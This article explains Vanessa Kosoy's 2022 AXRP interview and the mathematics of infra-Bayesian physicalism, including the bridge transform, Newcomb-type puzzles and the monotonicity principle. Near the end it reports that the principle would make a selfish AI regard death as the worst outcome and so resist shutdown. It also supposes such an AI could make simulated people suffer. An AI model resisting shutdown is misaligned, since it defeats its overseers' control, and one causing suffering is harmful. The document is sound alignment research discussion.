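# Vanessa Kosoy's 2022 AXRP interview on infra-Bayesian physicalism and the progress of her research agenda

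## What was Kosoy trying to solve, and what had changed since her first interview?

In April 2022 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, made her second appearance on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk research. She discussed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. She and Alexander Appel had posted the theory in late 2021 as *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism: a Formal Theory of Naturalized Induction*. In the episode, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan introduces her as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study whether advanced AI could threaten human survival. She had worked in software engineering for more than 15 years before moving to full-time research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue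 the goals people want them to.

The theory is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of learning agents strong enough to prove that an AI design is safe. In an interview for beginners about the agenda, she told Petillo that an agent is any system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is in, and uses them to make long-term plans. Kosoy starts from reinforcement learning theory, which studies agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards, and from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, and looks for what these models leave out. She argues for theory on the grounds that enough trial and error will produce capable agents, as evolution did, but no comparable process pushes those agents towards human values. MIRI has turned to policy work because it thinks time is short. Kosoy, who at the time of the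 Petillo interview expected several decades before AI became an existential danger, replied that policy can only delay the danger and that theory is the best use of the extra time.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Proofs about learning agents usually assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability, and updates those probabilities as it makes observations. If the prior gives the true environment any probability above zero, the agent's predictions converge on what actually happens. If the true environment is not among the hypotheses, this is no longer guaranteed. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which an agent watches coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias. In fact,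 the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. However many flips it sees, the agent ends each run giving a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, and that side then doesn't appear at all in the next, longer run.

Kosoy expects non-realizability whenever an agent deals with the real world, because the world includes the agent and other systems of similar power, and no agent can hold an exact model of something more complex than itself. One reader of the essay on Bayesianism objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process it could never simulate. Suppose it knows that a black box returns either the size of a graph's largest clique or the size of its largest independent set. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but the learner can find out which one the box returns by querying it once, with a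 graph in which every point is connected to every other. The reply in the same thread was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody can write down a learnable class of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel built for this situation, redefines a hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that includes every weighted average of its members. Such a set expresses Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that no single probability describes. The agent values each plan at its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest value. Formally, the value of a payoff f under a set Ψ is the minimum of E_μ[f] over all distributions μ in Ψ.

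In her first AXRP interview with Filan, in March 2021, Kosoy gave the example of an event whose probability p lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45. An agent that values bets by their lowest expected value would value a bet that pays 1 if the event happens at 0.3, since its expected value is p. It would value a bet that pays 1 if the event does not happen at 0.55, since its expected value is 1 − p, which is lowest at p = 0.45. The two values add up to 0.85, whereas a Bayesian's would add up to 1, which is what anyone holding both bets collects. The 0.15 difference is the width of the interval, and it reflects the agent's caution. At a price of 0.4, the agent will neither buy the first bet nor sell it.

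Caution of this sort helps when an opponent picks the bets, though it can look like a disadvantage otherwise. The essay on Bayesianism describes two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask, and a correct answer wins $1.10 while a wrong one loses $1. A Bayesian who treats Omega's choice as unrelated to his own answers expects to win 5 cents on each bet. But he is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and in every other case Omega can ask one that he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps every way Omega might choose in its set, finds that the worst case of any bet is a loss, and declines to play.

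In both interviews, Filan asked why the agent shouldn't simply average over the set, and Kosoy answered with an example about a sequence of bits. Every even bit is 0, and the agent has no idea how the odd bits behave. The matching convex set contains every distribution on which the even bits are certain to be 0, whatever it implies about the odd bits. Averaging collapses the set into one distribution, which makes definite predictions about the odd bits that may be wrong. According to Kosoy, this can also make the agent's predictions about the even bits worse. For example, a Bayesian agent might consider two hypotheses. On hypothesis A, the even bits are always 0 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. On hypothesis B, every bit is a fair coin flip. In the actual sequence, the even bits are always 0 and a third of the odd bits are 1. Hypothesis B gives each pair of bits a probability of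 0.25, while A gives the pairs a typical probability of about 0.21. The agent therefore ends up certain of B and guesses the even bits at random, even though A always predicts them correctly.

The example depends on A and B making different guesses about the odd bits. If they had made the same guess, it would have cancelled out and the agent would have learned the even bits. But a prior broad enough to be useful will contain many different guesses, and then errors about the rest of the world can stop the agent from learning the regular part. With convex sets, the agent is guaranteed at least the worst-case value as long as the truth lies inside the set. This is still a condition on the world, because the agent has an ordinary prior over many such sets and at least one of them must contain the truth. The worst-case value of a set wide enough to be safe may also be very low.

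### From March 2021 to April 2022

In her first interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of the type MIRI had been writing about in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. She then narrowed this to a very large class of them. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor called Omega has put $1 million in an opaque box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. A second box holds $1,000. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes because the choice can no longer affect their contents. Players who take both get $1,000, while those who take only the opaque box get $1 million.

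Kosoy's agent chooses one box by planning for the worst case. Its hypothesis leaves Omega's forecast open and adds that a false forecast leads to infinite reward. No observation can refute this claim, since Omega never errs. If the agent plans to take one box, it gets $1 million if Omega foresaw this and infinite reward if Omega foresaw two boxes, so the worst case is $1 million. If it plans to take both, the worst case is $1,000. Kosoy conceded that the infinite reward sounds odd and described a newer version that replaces it with an empty set of distributions, which is how the theory represents a contradiction. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) have since built a first working agent for simple decisions of this kind, and it picks the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem.

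Kosoy acknowledged in the same interview that the method fails on one version of transparent Newcomb. In this version, the player can see into both boxes, and Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the player, on finding it full, will take it alone. Even an agent that resolves to do this must plan for the possibility that Omega predicted the opposite and left the box empty. In that case the prediction is never tested, so no contradiction arises that would rule the possibility out. Kosoy and Appel call the condition that excludes such problems pseudocausality. It requires, roughly, that what happens not depend on what the agent would do in circumstances that have zero probability.

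*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* later defined the condition precisely for agents that face the same problem repeatedly. Its main theorem is that, under pseudocausality, a policy that is optimal in the infra-Bayesian model is also optimal in the real problem, in the limit of a very patient agent. Of the cases the paper works through, the theory fails only in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, where the agent learns to expect an empty box and settles for $1,000. If Omega sometimes fills the box at random, then given enough repetitions the agent learns to take only the large box when it is full. Kosoy had proposed adding noise in 2021, calling it "a little hacky".

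By 2022 she described the result more modestly, as behaviour "more or less equivalent" to functional decision theory, an earlier proposal for handling predictors. She also credited others with the theory's update rule, by which an agent revises its beliefs after an observation. The rule matters because naive revision can make an agent abandon a good plan, as in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. But an agent that stops considering tails once it sees heads will refuse to pay.

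Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching a constant to each distribution, and they call the result an a-measure. When an observation rules out a branch of events, the agent adds that branch's expected payoff to the constant, where a Bayesian would discard it. After heads, the constant is $500,000 in the case where Omega foresaw payment and zero in the case where Omega foresaw refusal. If the agent pays, the second case becomes a contradiction, and the first is worth $500,000 less half of $100. If it refuses, the first case becomes a contradiction, and the second is worth zero. So the agent pays, as it would have planned to before the toss. In 2022 Kosoy said that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule, stated in terms of orderings of policies. She still claimed the mathematical form of the rule, the link to reinforcement learning, and the application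 to Newcomb-type problems.

Kosoy had made uneven progress on the work she listed as unfinished in 2021. At that time she had only a plan for studying embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the physical world. The physicalism post gave it definitions and theorems. She had made little progress on game theory. In 2021 she expected to prove that infra-Bayesian agents playing against each other would converge to rationalizable strategies, which are strategies a player can justify with some reasonable belief about the opponents. When Filan asked in 2022 about games between programs that can read each other's source code, she answered, "I don't really have a good solution yet". She did not expect a solution to require physicalism.

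The logic Kosoy described in 2021, by contrast, had found a use. In it, intersecting two convex sets works like joining two statements with "and", and the physicalist theory uses this operation to work out what would follow if a given program returned 0. Her hope that such a logic might be easier to compute with than the classical kind did not come up again. In 2021 Kosoy also had some regret bounds for toy settings and planned a paper with more. These bounds are proved limits on how much worse a learning agent does than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. The physicalism post contained none for its own agents. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) later provided them for the older theory, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended them to a form of reinforcement learning.

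### What is wrong with Cartesian agents

Naturalized induction is MIRI's name for the problem of how an agent that is part of the world should learn about that world. Standard theory models a Cartesian agent, which is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. This model doesn't allow for anyone building, altering or destroying the agent. Kosoy knew of an earlier attempt by Orseau and Ring to fix this problem in AIXI, but she thought it had problems and noted that little had followed from it.

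Her main complaint is that a Cartesian agent such as AIXI is designed to favour simple hypotheses but has to accept a complicated one. AIXI uses the Solomonoff prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program length. Physics seems to vindicate this formal Occam's razor, since a few equations explain a great deal. But those equations describe quantum fields or particles, while a Cartesian agent needs to predict the pixels of its camera. Its hypothesis must therefore include a bridge rule, which translates between the laws of physics and the agent's own observations and actions. Kosoy called that translation "something monstrous". The added complexity could also lead the agent to favour simpler hypotheses in which it lives inside somebody else's simulation.

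The opposite problem appears when someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, and that the constants of nature are different from then on. Any physicist would dismiss this because it makes the laws of the universe depend on one camera. But for a Cartesian agent it is nearly as simple as ordinary physics, since "all pixels black" is very short to express in terms of observations. If the exception takes ten bits to write down, the strange hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the normal one. Observations made before the towel falls don't change that ratio, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then.

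Cartesian agents also have trouble reasoning about their own origins. People can treat their own existence as evidence for the theory of evolution, which explains it, and then use the theory to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent takes its existence as given, so it cannot treat that existence as evidence for a theory. Kosoy said in the interview that such agents cannot reason along these lines at all, which seems too strong. A Cartesian agent could still learn about evolution by watching bacteria, and its model of physics could cover times long before it was switched on.

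An obvious reply to the complaint about bridge rules is that the agent only has to learn the rule once, though picking out one computer in the universe and specifying how its inputs work may take a fair amount of data. The number of serious mistakes Solomonoff induction makes grows only in proportion to the length of the right hypothesis, so a few thousand extra bits mean at most a few thousand extra mistakes, and the agent is soon past them. Kosoy and Appel grant that the rule is short compared with a full description of the state of the universe, but they think it probably takes more bits than the laws of physics.

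Kosoy and Appel answer that learning time need not grow in proportion to length. An agent that must guess a password of n binary digits, and learns only whether each guess was right, needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, or about a thousand for ten digits and a million for twenty. Practical algorithms also have to compute the consequences of every extra hypothesis they consider. This shows that extra bits can be hard to learn for an agent that learns by acting, but not that the bits of a bridge rule are hard in the same way. A wrong password guess earns no partial credit, whereas every camera image carries some information about how the camera relates to the world. Kosoy and Appel had no proof that a physicalist agent learns faster, and said so in the post. The towel is harder to explain away, because there the agent loses too little by holding a bad hypothesis.

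## How does the theory let an agent find itself in the world?

Kosoy and Appel answer the towel problem with physicalist hypotheses, which describe the whole world from no particular point of view and contain no bridge rule. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in that world where the code is running. It should expect to see whatever inputs the code receives there. The theory therefore has to define what it means for a physical world to run a program, and most of its mathematics goes into that definition.

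### Joint beliefs about physics and programs

A hypothesis covers the physical world and the outputs of programs together. The physical world has a finite set Φ of possible states, each standing for an entire history of the universe. The programs form a finite list. A computational universe assigns an output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all computational universes. With two programs whose possible outputs are 0 and 1, Γ has four members. If both programs halt, only one member is right, but an agent that hasn't run them doesn't know which. A program that never halts has no output, but Kosoy told Filan that a computational universe can assign it one anyway, since no observation will ever contradict the assignment.

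The hypothesis, written Θ, is an infra-Bayesian belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. For example, when a computer is about to print the result of a long calculation, the agent may have no idea what the result is or what will appear on the screen, but still be sure that the two will match. Kosoy calls such a link entanglement. Nobody has to tell the agent which objects compute what, because its prior covers hypotheses with many different entanglements and the evidence narrows them down.

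Each hypothesis has its own Φ. One might describe the world in terms of tennis balls, another in terms of atoms or quantum fields, so the agent can use whichever description makes the laws of physics simplest. Kosoy and Appel wanted a prior that favours simple hypotheses but did not define one for this setting. In the interview, Kosoy suggested adapting the Solomonoff prior by giving its programs access to an oracle, whose unpredictable answers would provide the Knightian uncertainty.

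The theory also changes some of the conventions of infra-Bayesianism. It counts losses instead of payoffs, so the worst case is now a maximum. Its convex sets contain contributions, which are like probability distributions except that they may add up to less than 1. Missing probability counts as zero loss, which is the best possible result when losses are never negative. It therefore marks a contradiction, as infinite reward did in Kosoy's treatment of Newcomb's problem. To work out what would follow if a program returned 0, the agent keeps only the contributions that give no probability to any other output.

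### The bridge transform

Informally, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program returned something else. The bridge transform turns this into a calculation. To each pair (y, x) it adds a set α of the computational universes consistent with what can be inferred about computations from the physical state. A program is realized if all members of α agree on its output. If α contains only y, every program is realized, and if α is all of Γ, none is. In an intermediate case with two programs, α might contain only the universe where both return 0 and the universe where both return 1. It can then be inferred from the physical world that the outputs are equal, but not what they are.

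Definition 1.1 in Kosoy and Appel's post sets two conditions. A contribution θ over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transformed belief Br(Θ) if and only if:

- supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ, where elΓ is the set of pairs (y, α) with y ∈ α;
- for every function s: Γ → Γ, pr_Γ×Φ [χ_elΓ×Φ · (s × id)_* θ] ∈ Θ.

The first condition means that θ gives probability only to triples in which the true computational universe y is a member of α. The second describes a test that replaces every y with s(y), leaving α and x unchanged. The test deletes the probability of any triple whose new universe lies outside its α, and then ignores α. What remains must be a contribution that the original hypothesis already contained. This keeps α from being too large, because the hypothesis has to allow each member of α alongside the same physical state.

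For example, suppose a screen always shows the output of a single program, and a candidate puts all its probability on output 0, a screen showing 0, and α = {0, 1}. The function that turns every output into 1 produces a world where the program returns 1 and the screen shows 0. The hypothesis rules that out, so the candidate fails. With α = {0}, the same function moves the output outside α, all the probability disappears, and the candidate passes. So the program is realized. If the screen stayed blank whatever the program returned, α = {0, 1} would pass too.

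In less clear-cut cases, the program affects the physical world only some of the time. Suppose there are two physical outcomes, A and B. If the program returns 0, they have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and if it returns 1, they have probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The agent has no view about which output is correct. The overlap between the two distributions is the smaller of the two probabilities for each outcome.

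| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program returns 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Program returns 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Shared part | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Remainder if it returns 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remainder if it returns 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The world behaves as if it tossed a fair coin. On heads, it does not run the program and picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. On tails, it runs the program and shows A if the output is 0 and B if the output is 1. The chance of tails equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. Here that distance is 0.5. According to Proposition 2.5, no split of this kind can have a smaller chance of running the program.

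Proposition 2.6 states that the highest probability the bridge transform allows for the program being unrealized is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is again 0.5. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* bounds this probability separately for each physical outcome. A function s can turn all the probability that a candidate assigns to outcome A together with α = {0, 1} into cases where the program returns 1. The hypothesis gives A a probability of at most 0.3 in those cases, so the candidate can't assign more than 0.3 to that combination. For B the limit is 0.2, from the cases where the program returns 0, and the two limits add up to 0.5.

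This is only an upper limit. The program might be realized with certainty, because a more detailed description of the world could show that something too small to appear in Φ depends on its output. The agent can therefore be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't. This asymmetry leads to the monotonicity principle, under which an agent of the original theory can never prefer that fewer computations be realized. A 2025 version of the transform removes this constraint.

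Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties, and say that the intuition about changing outputs came later. Some of these properties are what one would hope for. A more detailed Φ can reveal more realized programs but never fewer. Extra detail that doesn't depend on any program, given the coarser state, changes nothing. An agent that learns a mathematical fact can apply it before or after the transform with the same result. But these properties don't single out the definition. According to *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to a toy quantum system, testing candidates against every function from Γ to Γ "doesn't feel fully principled as of now". Such a function can scramble whole computational universes without regard to the separate programs that make them up.

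Realization may also not be objective. If a hypothesis takes some mathematical fact for granted, the transform always treats that fact as realized, so what counts as realized seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned the fact, the fact leaves a trace there, and anyone who knows how the agent reasons should agree that the fact is realized. They hoped to turn this argument into a theorem about agreement between agents.

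### Looking for one's own source code

In the theory, an agent's source code is a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. A program can always obtain its own code through a standard trick called quining. In the interview, Kosoy imagined an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its code running on the input "red room", where the output determines which hand it lifts. It then compares the world in which the code returns "left" with the world in which it returns "right". If the two worlds differ physically, the universe is running the code on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

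This replaces a bridge rule without lengthening the hypothesis, since the agent already has its source code. It also makes the strange hypothesis about the towel much longer. A physicalist hypothesis in which the constants of nature change when one camera goes black has to specify that camera, or the program reading it, in terms of physics and computation. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this adds about as many bits as the agent's source code contains. An exception that long leaves the strange hypothesis with practically no weight, unlike the ten-bit exception in the Cartesian case.

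Kosoy argues that people can use the theory even though they don't know their own source code. She says the theory gives them a procedure to follow, and that procedure can use quining to read its own code. Someone who follows it is in effect running a physicalist agent in their head.

AIXI, a Cartesian agent, could not discover all this for itself by treating physicalism as one more hypothesis. The hypothesis would have to include AIXI's source code, and AIXI is uncomputable, so no finite program describes it. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with access to a powerful enough computer might avoid this problem, because the computer could run a short version of the agent's code. She and Appel were still unsure how far this would work. Even if such an agent reasoned as a physicalist, she said, researchers would still need the theory to predict its behaviour.

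### Which actions the agent answers for

A physicalist agent chooses in advance a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history it might observe. It compares policies by considering what the world would be like if its code followed each one. The naive approach is to keep only the computational universes in which the code returns the policy's action on every possible input.

This approach runs into trouble because someone might run the agent's code on invented memories. Suppose an agent can do an easy experiment that reveals which of two buttons is safe, and the obvious policy is to press the button that the experiment favours. Suppose also that a simulator somewhere starts a copy of the agent with a false memory of the experiment favouring button A, and causes harm if the copy presses A. The naive approach counts that harm against the policy. Since the real agent and the copy have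 identical memories, the policy can't treat them differently, and the agent may be unable to act on what it has learned. Kosoy and Appel conclude that no guarantee about learning is possible for an agent that can't trust its memory.

Their "fair" counterfactuals limit what the agent answers for. Given a pair (y, α), a policy has to match the code's output on a history h only if h meets two conditions:

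- at every earlier point in h, all the members of α agree that the code returns the action that h records;
- what h records about the results of the agent's computer is consistent with y.

The first condition requires that the universe ran the agent at each step of its remembered past, and that the agent did what it remembers doing. The simulated copy with a false memory fails this condition, so the agent treats the copy's behaviour as an external event. Sleep and anaesthesia don't cause problems, because the history resumes where it left off. The second condition is there because Kosoy and Appel give the agent a computer to run programs on. The agent can learn from this computer only if it isn't held responsible for cases where the computer returns wrong results.

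Kosoy and Appel called this definition tentative. It is meant to make learning possible, but they had no regret bounds to show that it does. Their one result in its favour is that the worlds compatible with a policy depend only on what the policy does on possible inputs, and not on histories in which the agent remembers doing something it would not have done. According to *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, all of its theorems hold for both the naive and the fair versions, so the quantum work doesn't settle the matter either. The paper uses the naive version because it is simpler.

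### Losses and the choice of policy

A loss function normally assigns a number to each observation or physical state. A physicalist agent can't define its loss over physical states, because every hypothesis has its own space of them, Φ. An agent that wanted paperclips would need a translation from quantum fields to paperclips, which is another bridge rule with the same faults. With that rule, a hypothesis on which the constants of nature change once all paperclips are red would have a short description. Kosoy and Appel instead define the loss L on pairs (y, α), so it depends on which computations are realized and on their outputs. A selfish agent cares about which inputs the universe runs the agent's code on. An agent that wants paperclips picks a theory of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition, and wants the universe to run computations of that theory that contain many paperclips.

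If the prior gives weight ζ(i) to hypothesis Θ_i, the loss of a policy π is

L_pol(π, ζ) = (Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤_C(π))(L),

where C(π) is the set of pairs (y, α) that are compatible with π under the fair counterfactuals, and ⊤_C(π) is the set of all contributions confined to those pairs. To evaluate the formula, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, discards the physical states, and averages the results using the prior weights. It then keeps the contributions compatible with π and takes the highest expected loss among them. The best policy is the one for which this number is lowest.

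The agent has to check whether a program is realized under each hypothesis before averaging the hypotheses. For example, a screen might show a program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another, with both weighted equally. The program is realized under both. But if the agent averaged the hypotheses first, without keeping track of which was which, the screen might carry no information about the output, and the program could count as unrealized.

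One reader asked what Φ contributes if the agent discards it in the end. Kosoy answered that Φ affects the prior, because the weight of a hypothesis should depend on how simple its account of physics is. She thought it might be possible to reformulate the theory without Φ, but not without the bridge transform.

Ordinary probability distributions would not work here, because the bridge transform would then imply that, more or less, every program is always running. Suppose that nothing in the world depends on a certain program, and that a Bayesian agent gives each of its two outputs a probability of one half. A candidate whose probabilities add up to 1 must then also put one half on each output. If any of the half on output 1 came with α = {0, 1}, changing every output to 0 would push the probability of 0 above one half, which would violate the hypothesis. The same is true of the half on output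 0, with the outputs swapped. So α can contain only one output, and the program counts as realized even though nothing depends on it. Under Knightian uncertainty, either output can have any probability under the hypothesis, so the argument fails.

Counterfactuals also fail if the agent assigns probabilities to its own actions. An agent that is 99% sure it will turn left would evaluate turning right by keeping only the 1% of probability where it turns right and counting the missing 99% as zero loss. Turning right would look almost perfect only because the agent didn't expect to do it. The agent therefore needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future actions too.

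### Does it agree with the ordinary theory?

A theory that removes the boundary between agent and environment should still give the usual answers to problems that have that boundary. Kosoy and Appel proved that the theory does this for causal environments, where what happens depends only on actions the agent has actually taken. To translate such a problem, they take Γ to be the set of the agent's possible policies and Φ to be the set of complete sequences of actions and observations, and they assume total uncertainty about which policy the code follows.

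Suppose one button wins a game with probability 0.8, another wins with probability 0.3, and losing the game counts as a loss of 1. The buttons have expected losses of 0.2 and 0.7 in the ordinary theory. Now suppose the agent presses the better button, wins, and takes one more action. The largest possible α contains every policy that would have produced this sequence. These policies match on what the agent did but differ on what it would have done after losing. The realized computations are therefore the ones along the history that occurred, and the agent's physicalist loss for the better button is 0.2, the same as in the ordinary theory.

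The theorem uses a loss function for selfish agents. For each history the agent has lived through, the function assumes the worst possible continuation of any unfinished part, and it counts only the best of these histories. If there is only one history and it is complete, this equals the ordinary loss. The theorem also holds for convex sets of causal environments. A second theorem covers agents with access to a general computer, provided the other programs the computer can run are not entangled with the agent's own code.

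Without that proviso, the two theories differ. A physicalist agent that simulates itself on the computer should expect to experience the simulation, whereas a Cartesian agent would regard it as just another calculation. The theories can also differ when a predictor runs the simulation. In counterfactual mugging, Omega has to find out after tails what the agent would have done after heads. If it does this by running the agent's code on a history that includes heads, a selfish physicalist agent counts that history among its own experiences, which can change its loss.

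Kosoy and Appel expected that agents with less selfish loss functions could avoid the discrepancy, but left this for later work. So the proof of agreement covers ordinary reinforcement learning but not the wider class of pseudocausal problems, which includes many puzzles about predictors that infra-Bayesianism could already handle.

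## What does the theory imply about value, copies and quantum mechanics?

A physicalist agent's loss depends only on computations, so the agent can't care what those computations are made of. This position is called computationalism, and Kosoy accepted its consequences, telling Filan that "there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing".

### Simulations and copies

Filan tested the idea on two worlds, one that runs on quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of a classical universe, and one that runs on classical mechanics and contains a simulation of a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss can't really differ between them. The agent also can't want chairs if physics is classical and sofas if it is quantum. She thought a person could find this objectionable or liberating. On the liberating view, how much someone likes trees or happy people shouldn't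 depend on whether the universe is made of strings or quarks.

Computationalism lets an agent care about things it never observes, such as a stranger's suffering. A loss defined on observations and actions can't express this. Computationalism also lets two agents with different sensors have the same loss function, because facts about programs don't depend on either agent's point of view. Kosoy connected this to a problem that the alignment researcher Abram Demski had recently discussed. If an AI's beliefs are all about its own inputs, it is unclear what it would mean for the AI to tell a human the truth. Under computationalism, the AI and the human can both refer to the same facts about which programs run and what they return.

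Translating a value into computations involves choices. For an agent that wants diamonds, the designer could define "diamond" by its chemical properties or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics. The two definitions may pick out the same things in this universe but different things in another, and Kosoy and Appel treat the choice as a matter of convention. They did not know what to do if the theory of physics used in the definition is itself random. For human values, they imagined a loss function built on a "theory of people" that is implicit in the brain, but they did not develop the idea further.

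One reader of *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* objected that a world made only of information seems even less able than ordinary physics to explain conscious experience. The same information can take different forms, the reader argued, and reading a wine's label is not the same as drinking the wine. The mathematics can't resolve this objection, because the definition of the loss function assumes computationalism.

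The set α records whether a computation is realized but not how often, so it makes no difference to the agent whether the universe runs its code on a given history once or 80 times. Kosoy defended this with examples. Two servers running the same AI in different rooms seem to be two copies, and moving them into one room doesn't seem to change that. But it is unclear whether there are still two copies when a single computer calculates every byte twice to catch errors from cosmic rays, or just has thicker wires. She concluded that there is no such thing as the number of copies. Only different histories count separately, as when the universe runs the agent's code on one history with a red room and another with a green room.

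This gives an answer to an old question in anthropics, the study of what people can infer from their own existence. Some philosophers hold that a universe with ten people exactly like you is ten times as likely to be yours as a universe with one. A physicalist agent treats the two alike. It can largely ignore hypotheses in which its code never runs. Hypotheses in which its code runs on nearly every history usually have little influence too, because every experience then occurs whatever the agent does.

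The thick-wires argument shows that copies have no sharp boundaries, but many things that matter come in degrees. The all-or-nothing rule also draws an odd boundary, since a million identical simulations of a happy afternoon are worth no more than one, but a loss function can count both of two simulations that differ by a single pixel.

### Why the agent can't wish a computation away

Under the 2021 theory's monotonicity principle, an agent can never prefer that fewer computations be realized. Kosoy called this principle the "weirdest and most controversial" thing about the framework.

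The principle follows because the agent can't rule out that a program is running, since a finer description of the world might always reveal it. Kosoy imagined something below the quantum fields that encodes lots of suffering humans. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it must plan as if any program it dislikes is running whatever it does, so the dislike can't favour one plan over another.

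In a discussion thread, *Could you explain what the monotonicity principle is*, Kosoy gave the example of a selfish agent that can have two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle requires that having neither experience be at least as bad as any other case, and that having both be at least as good. Suppose a designer ignores this and assigns a loss of 1 to neither experience, 0 to the red room alone, 2 to the green room alone and 1 to both. Under these losses, not existing is better than seeing only the green room. By Proposition 3.1 of the 2021 post, however, the agent will behave as if each case had the highest loss among all cases that include at least the same experiences.

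| What is realized | Loss as designed | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| Red room only | 0 | 1 |
| Green room only | 2 | 2 |
| Both rooms | 1 | 1 |

A world that seems to contain no copy of the agent might contain one in the green room, so non-existence now has a loss of 2 and is no better than the green room. A world that seems to contain a copy only in the red room might also contain one in the green room, so the agent is indifferent between the red room alone and both rooms.

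For a selfish agent, then, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel noted that this makes it harder to get a selfish AI to shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Adding a world that never interacts with this one can't make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. The selfish loss function in the post also counts only the best-off copy. The principle doesn't require this, since a suitable sum over programs would also satisfy it, but every permitted loss function has the other consequences.

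People can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. When a reader asked how the framework could describe them, Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know." The 2021 post offers four responses, roughly in order of plausibility. The first is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists, since nothing in evolution required them to be. Describing their preferences might then require a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, perhaps with an extra rule for which of several copies "I" will experience. One reader later suggested, with little confidence, that people evolved such single-minded drives to avoid intense suffering that these can become a wish not to exist.

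The second response is that something is wrong with the formalism. The third is that nobody can be certain what follows death, because an agent facing death has never died before. Some chance of an afterlife makes death look better than the worst case, so a person who seems to prefer death may not be fully convinced that it is the end. This doesn't explain someone who is convinced that death is the end and still prefers it to torture. The last response is to accept the principle and its consequences.

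Kosoy and Appel also argued that an AI bound by the principle might not be badly misaligned. They imagined an AI that learns its user's loss function and acts on the monotonic version of it. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but if those are the only options left, something has already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some terrible, though it would usually have no reason to. The exception they gave was an AI seeking a compromise between users, which might build a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities. They warned that they could easily have overlooked other failures. One possibility is that an AI that simulates people to predict them could make them suffer as a by-product, because under the monotonicity principle the suffering itself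 can't give it a reason to avoid causing it.

### The conservative bridge transform

Marcus Ogren took up the second response in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) and credits the mathematics to Kosoy. Ogren calls the original bridge transform "liberal" and introduces a "conservative" one. It starts from the liberal result and keeps only the maximal contributions, those in which α can't be made larger without leaving the set. A larger α means fewer realized computations, so this step removes cases in which programs run even though nothing in the hypothesis requires it. Further steps restore the properties that a belief of this type needs, such as convexity.

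If a screen stays blank whatever a program returns, the liberal transform leaves open that the program is running, whereas an agent using the conservative transform concludes that it is not. The agent with the two rooms can then, as designed, prefer non-existence, with a loss of 1, to the green room, with a loss of 2. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the luckiest copy.

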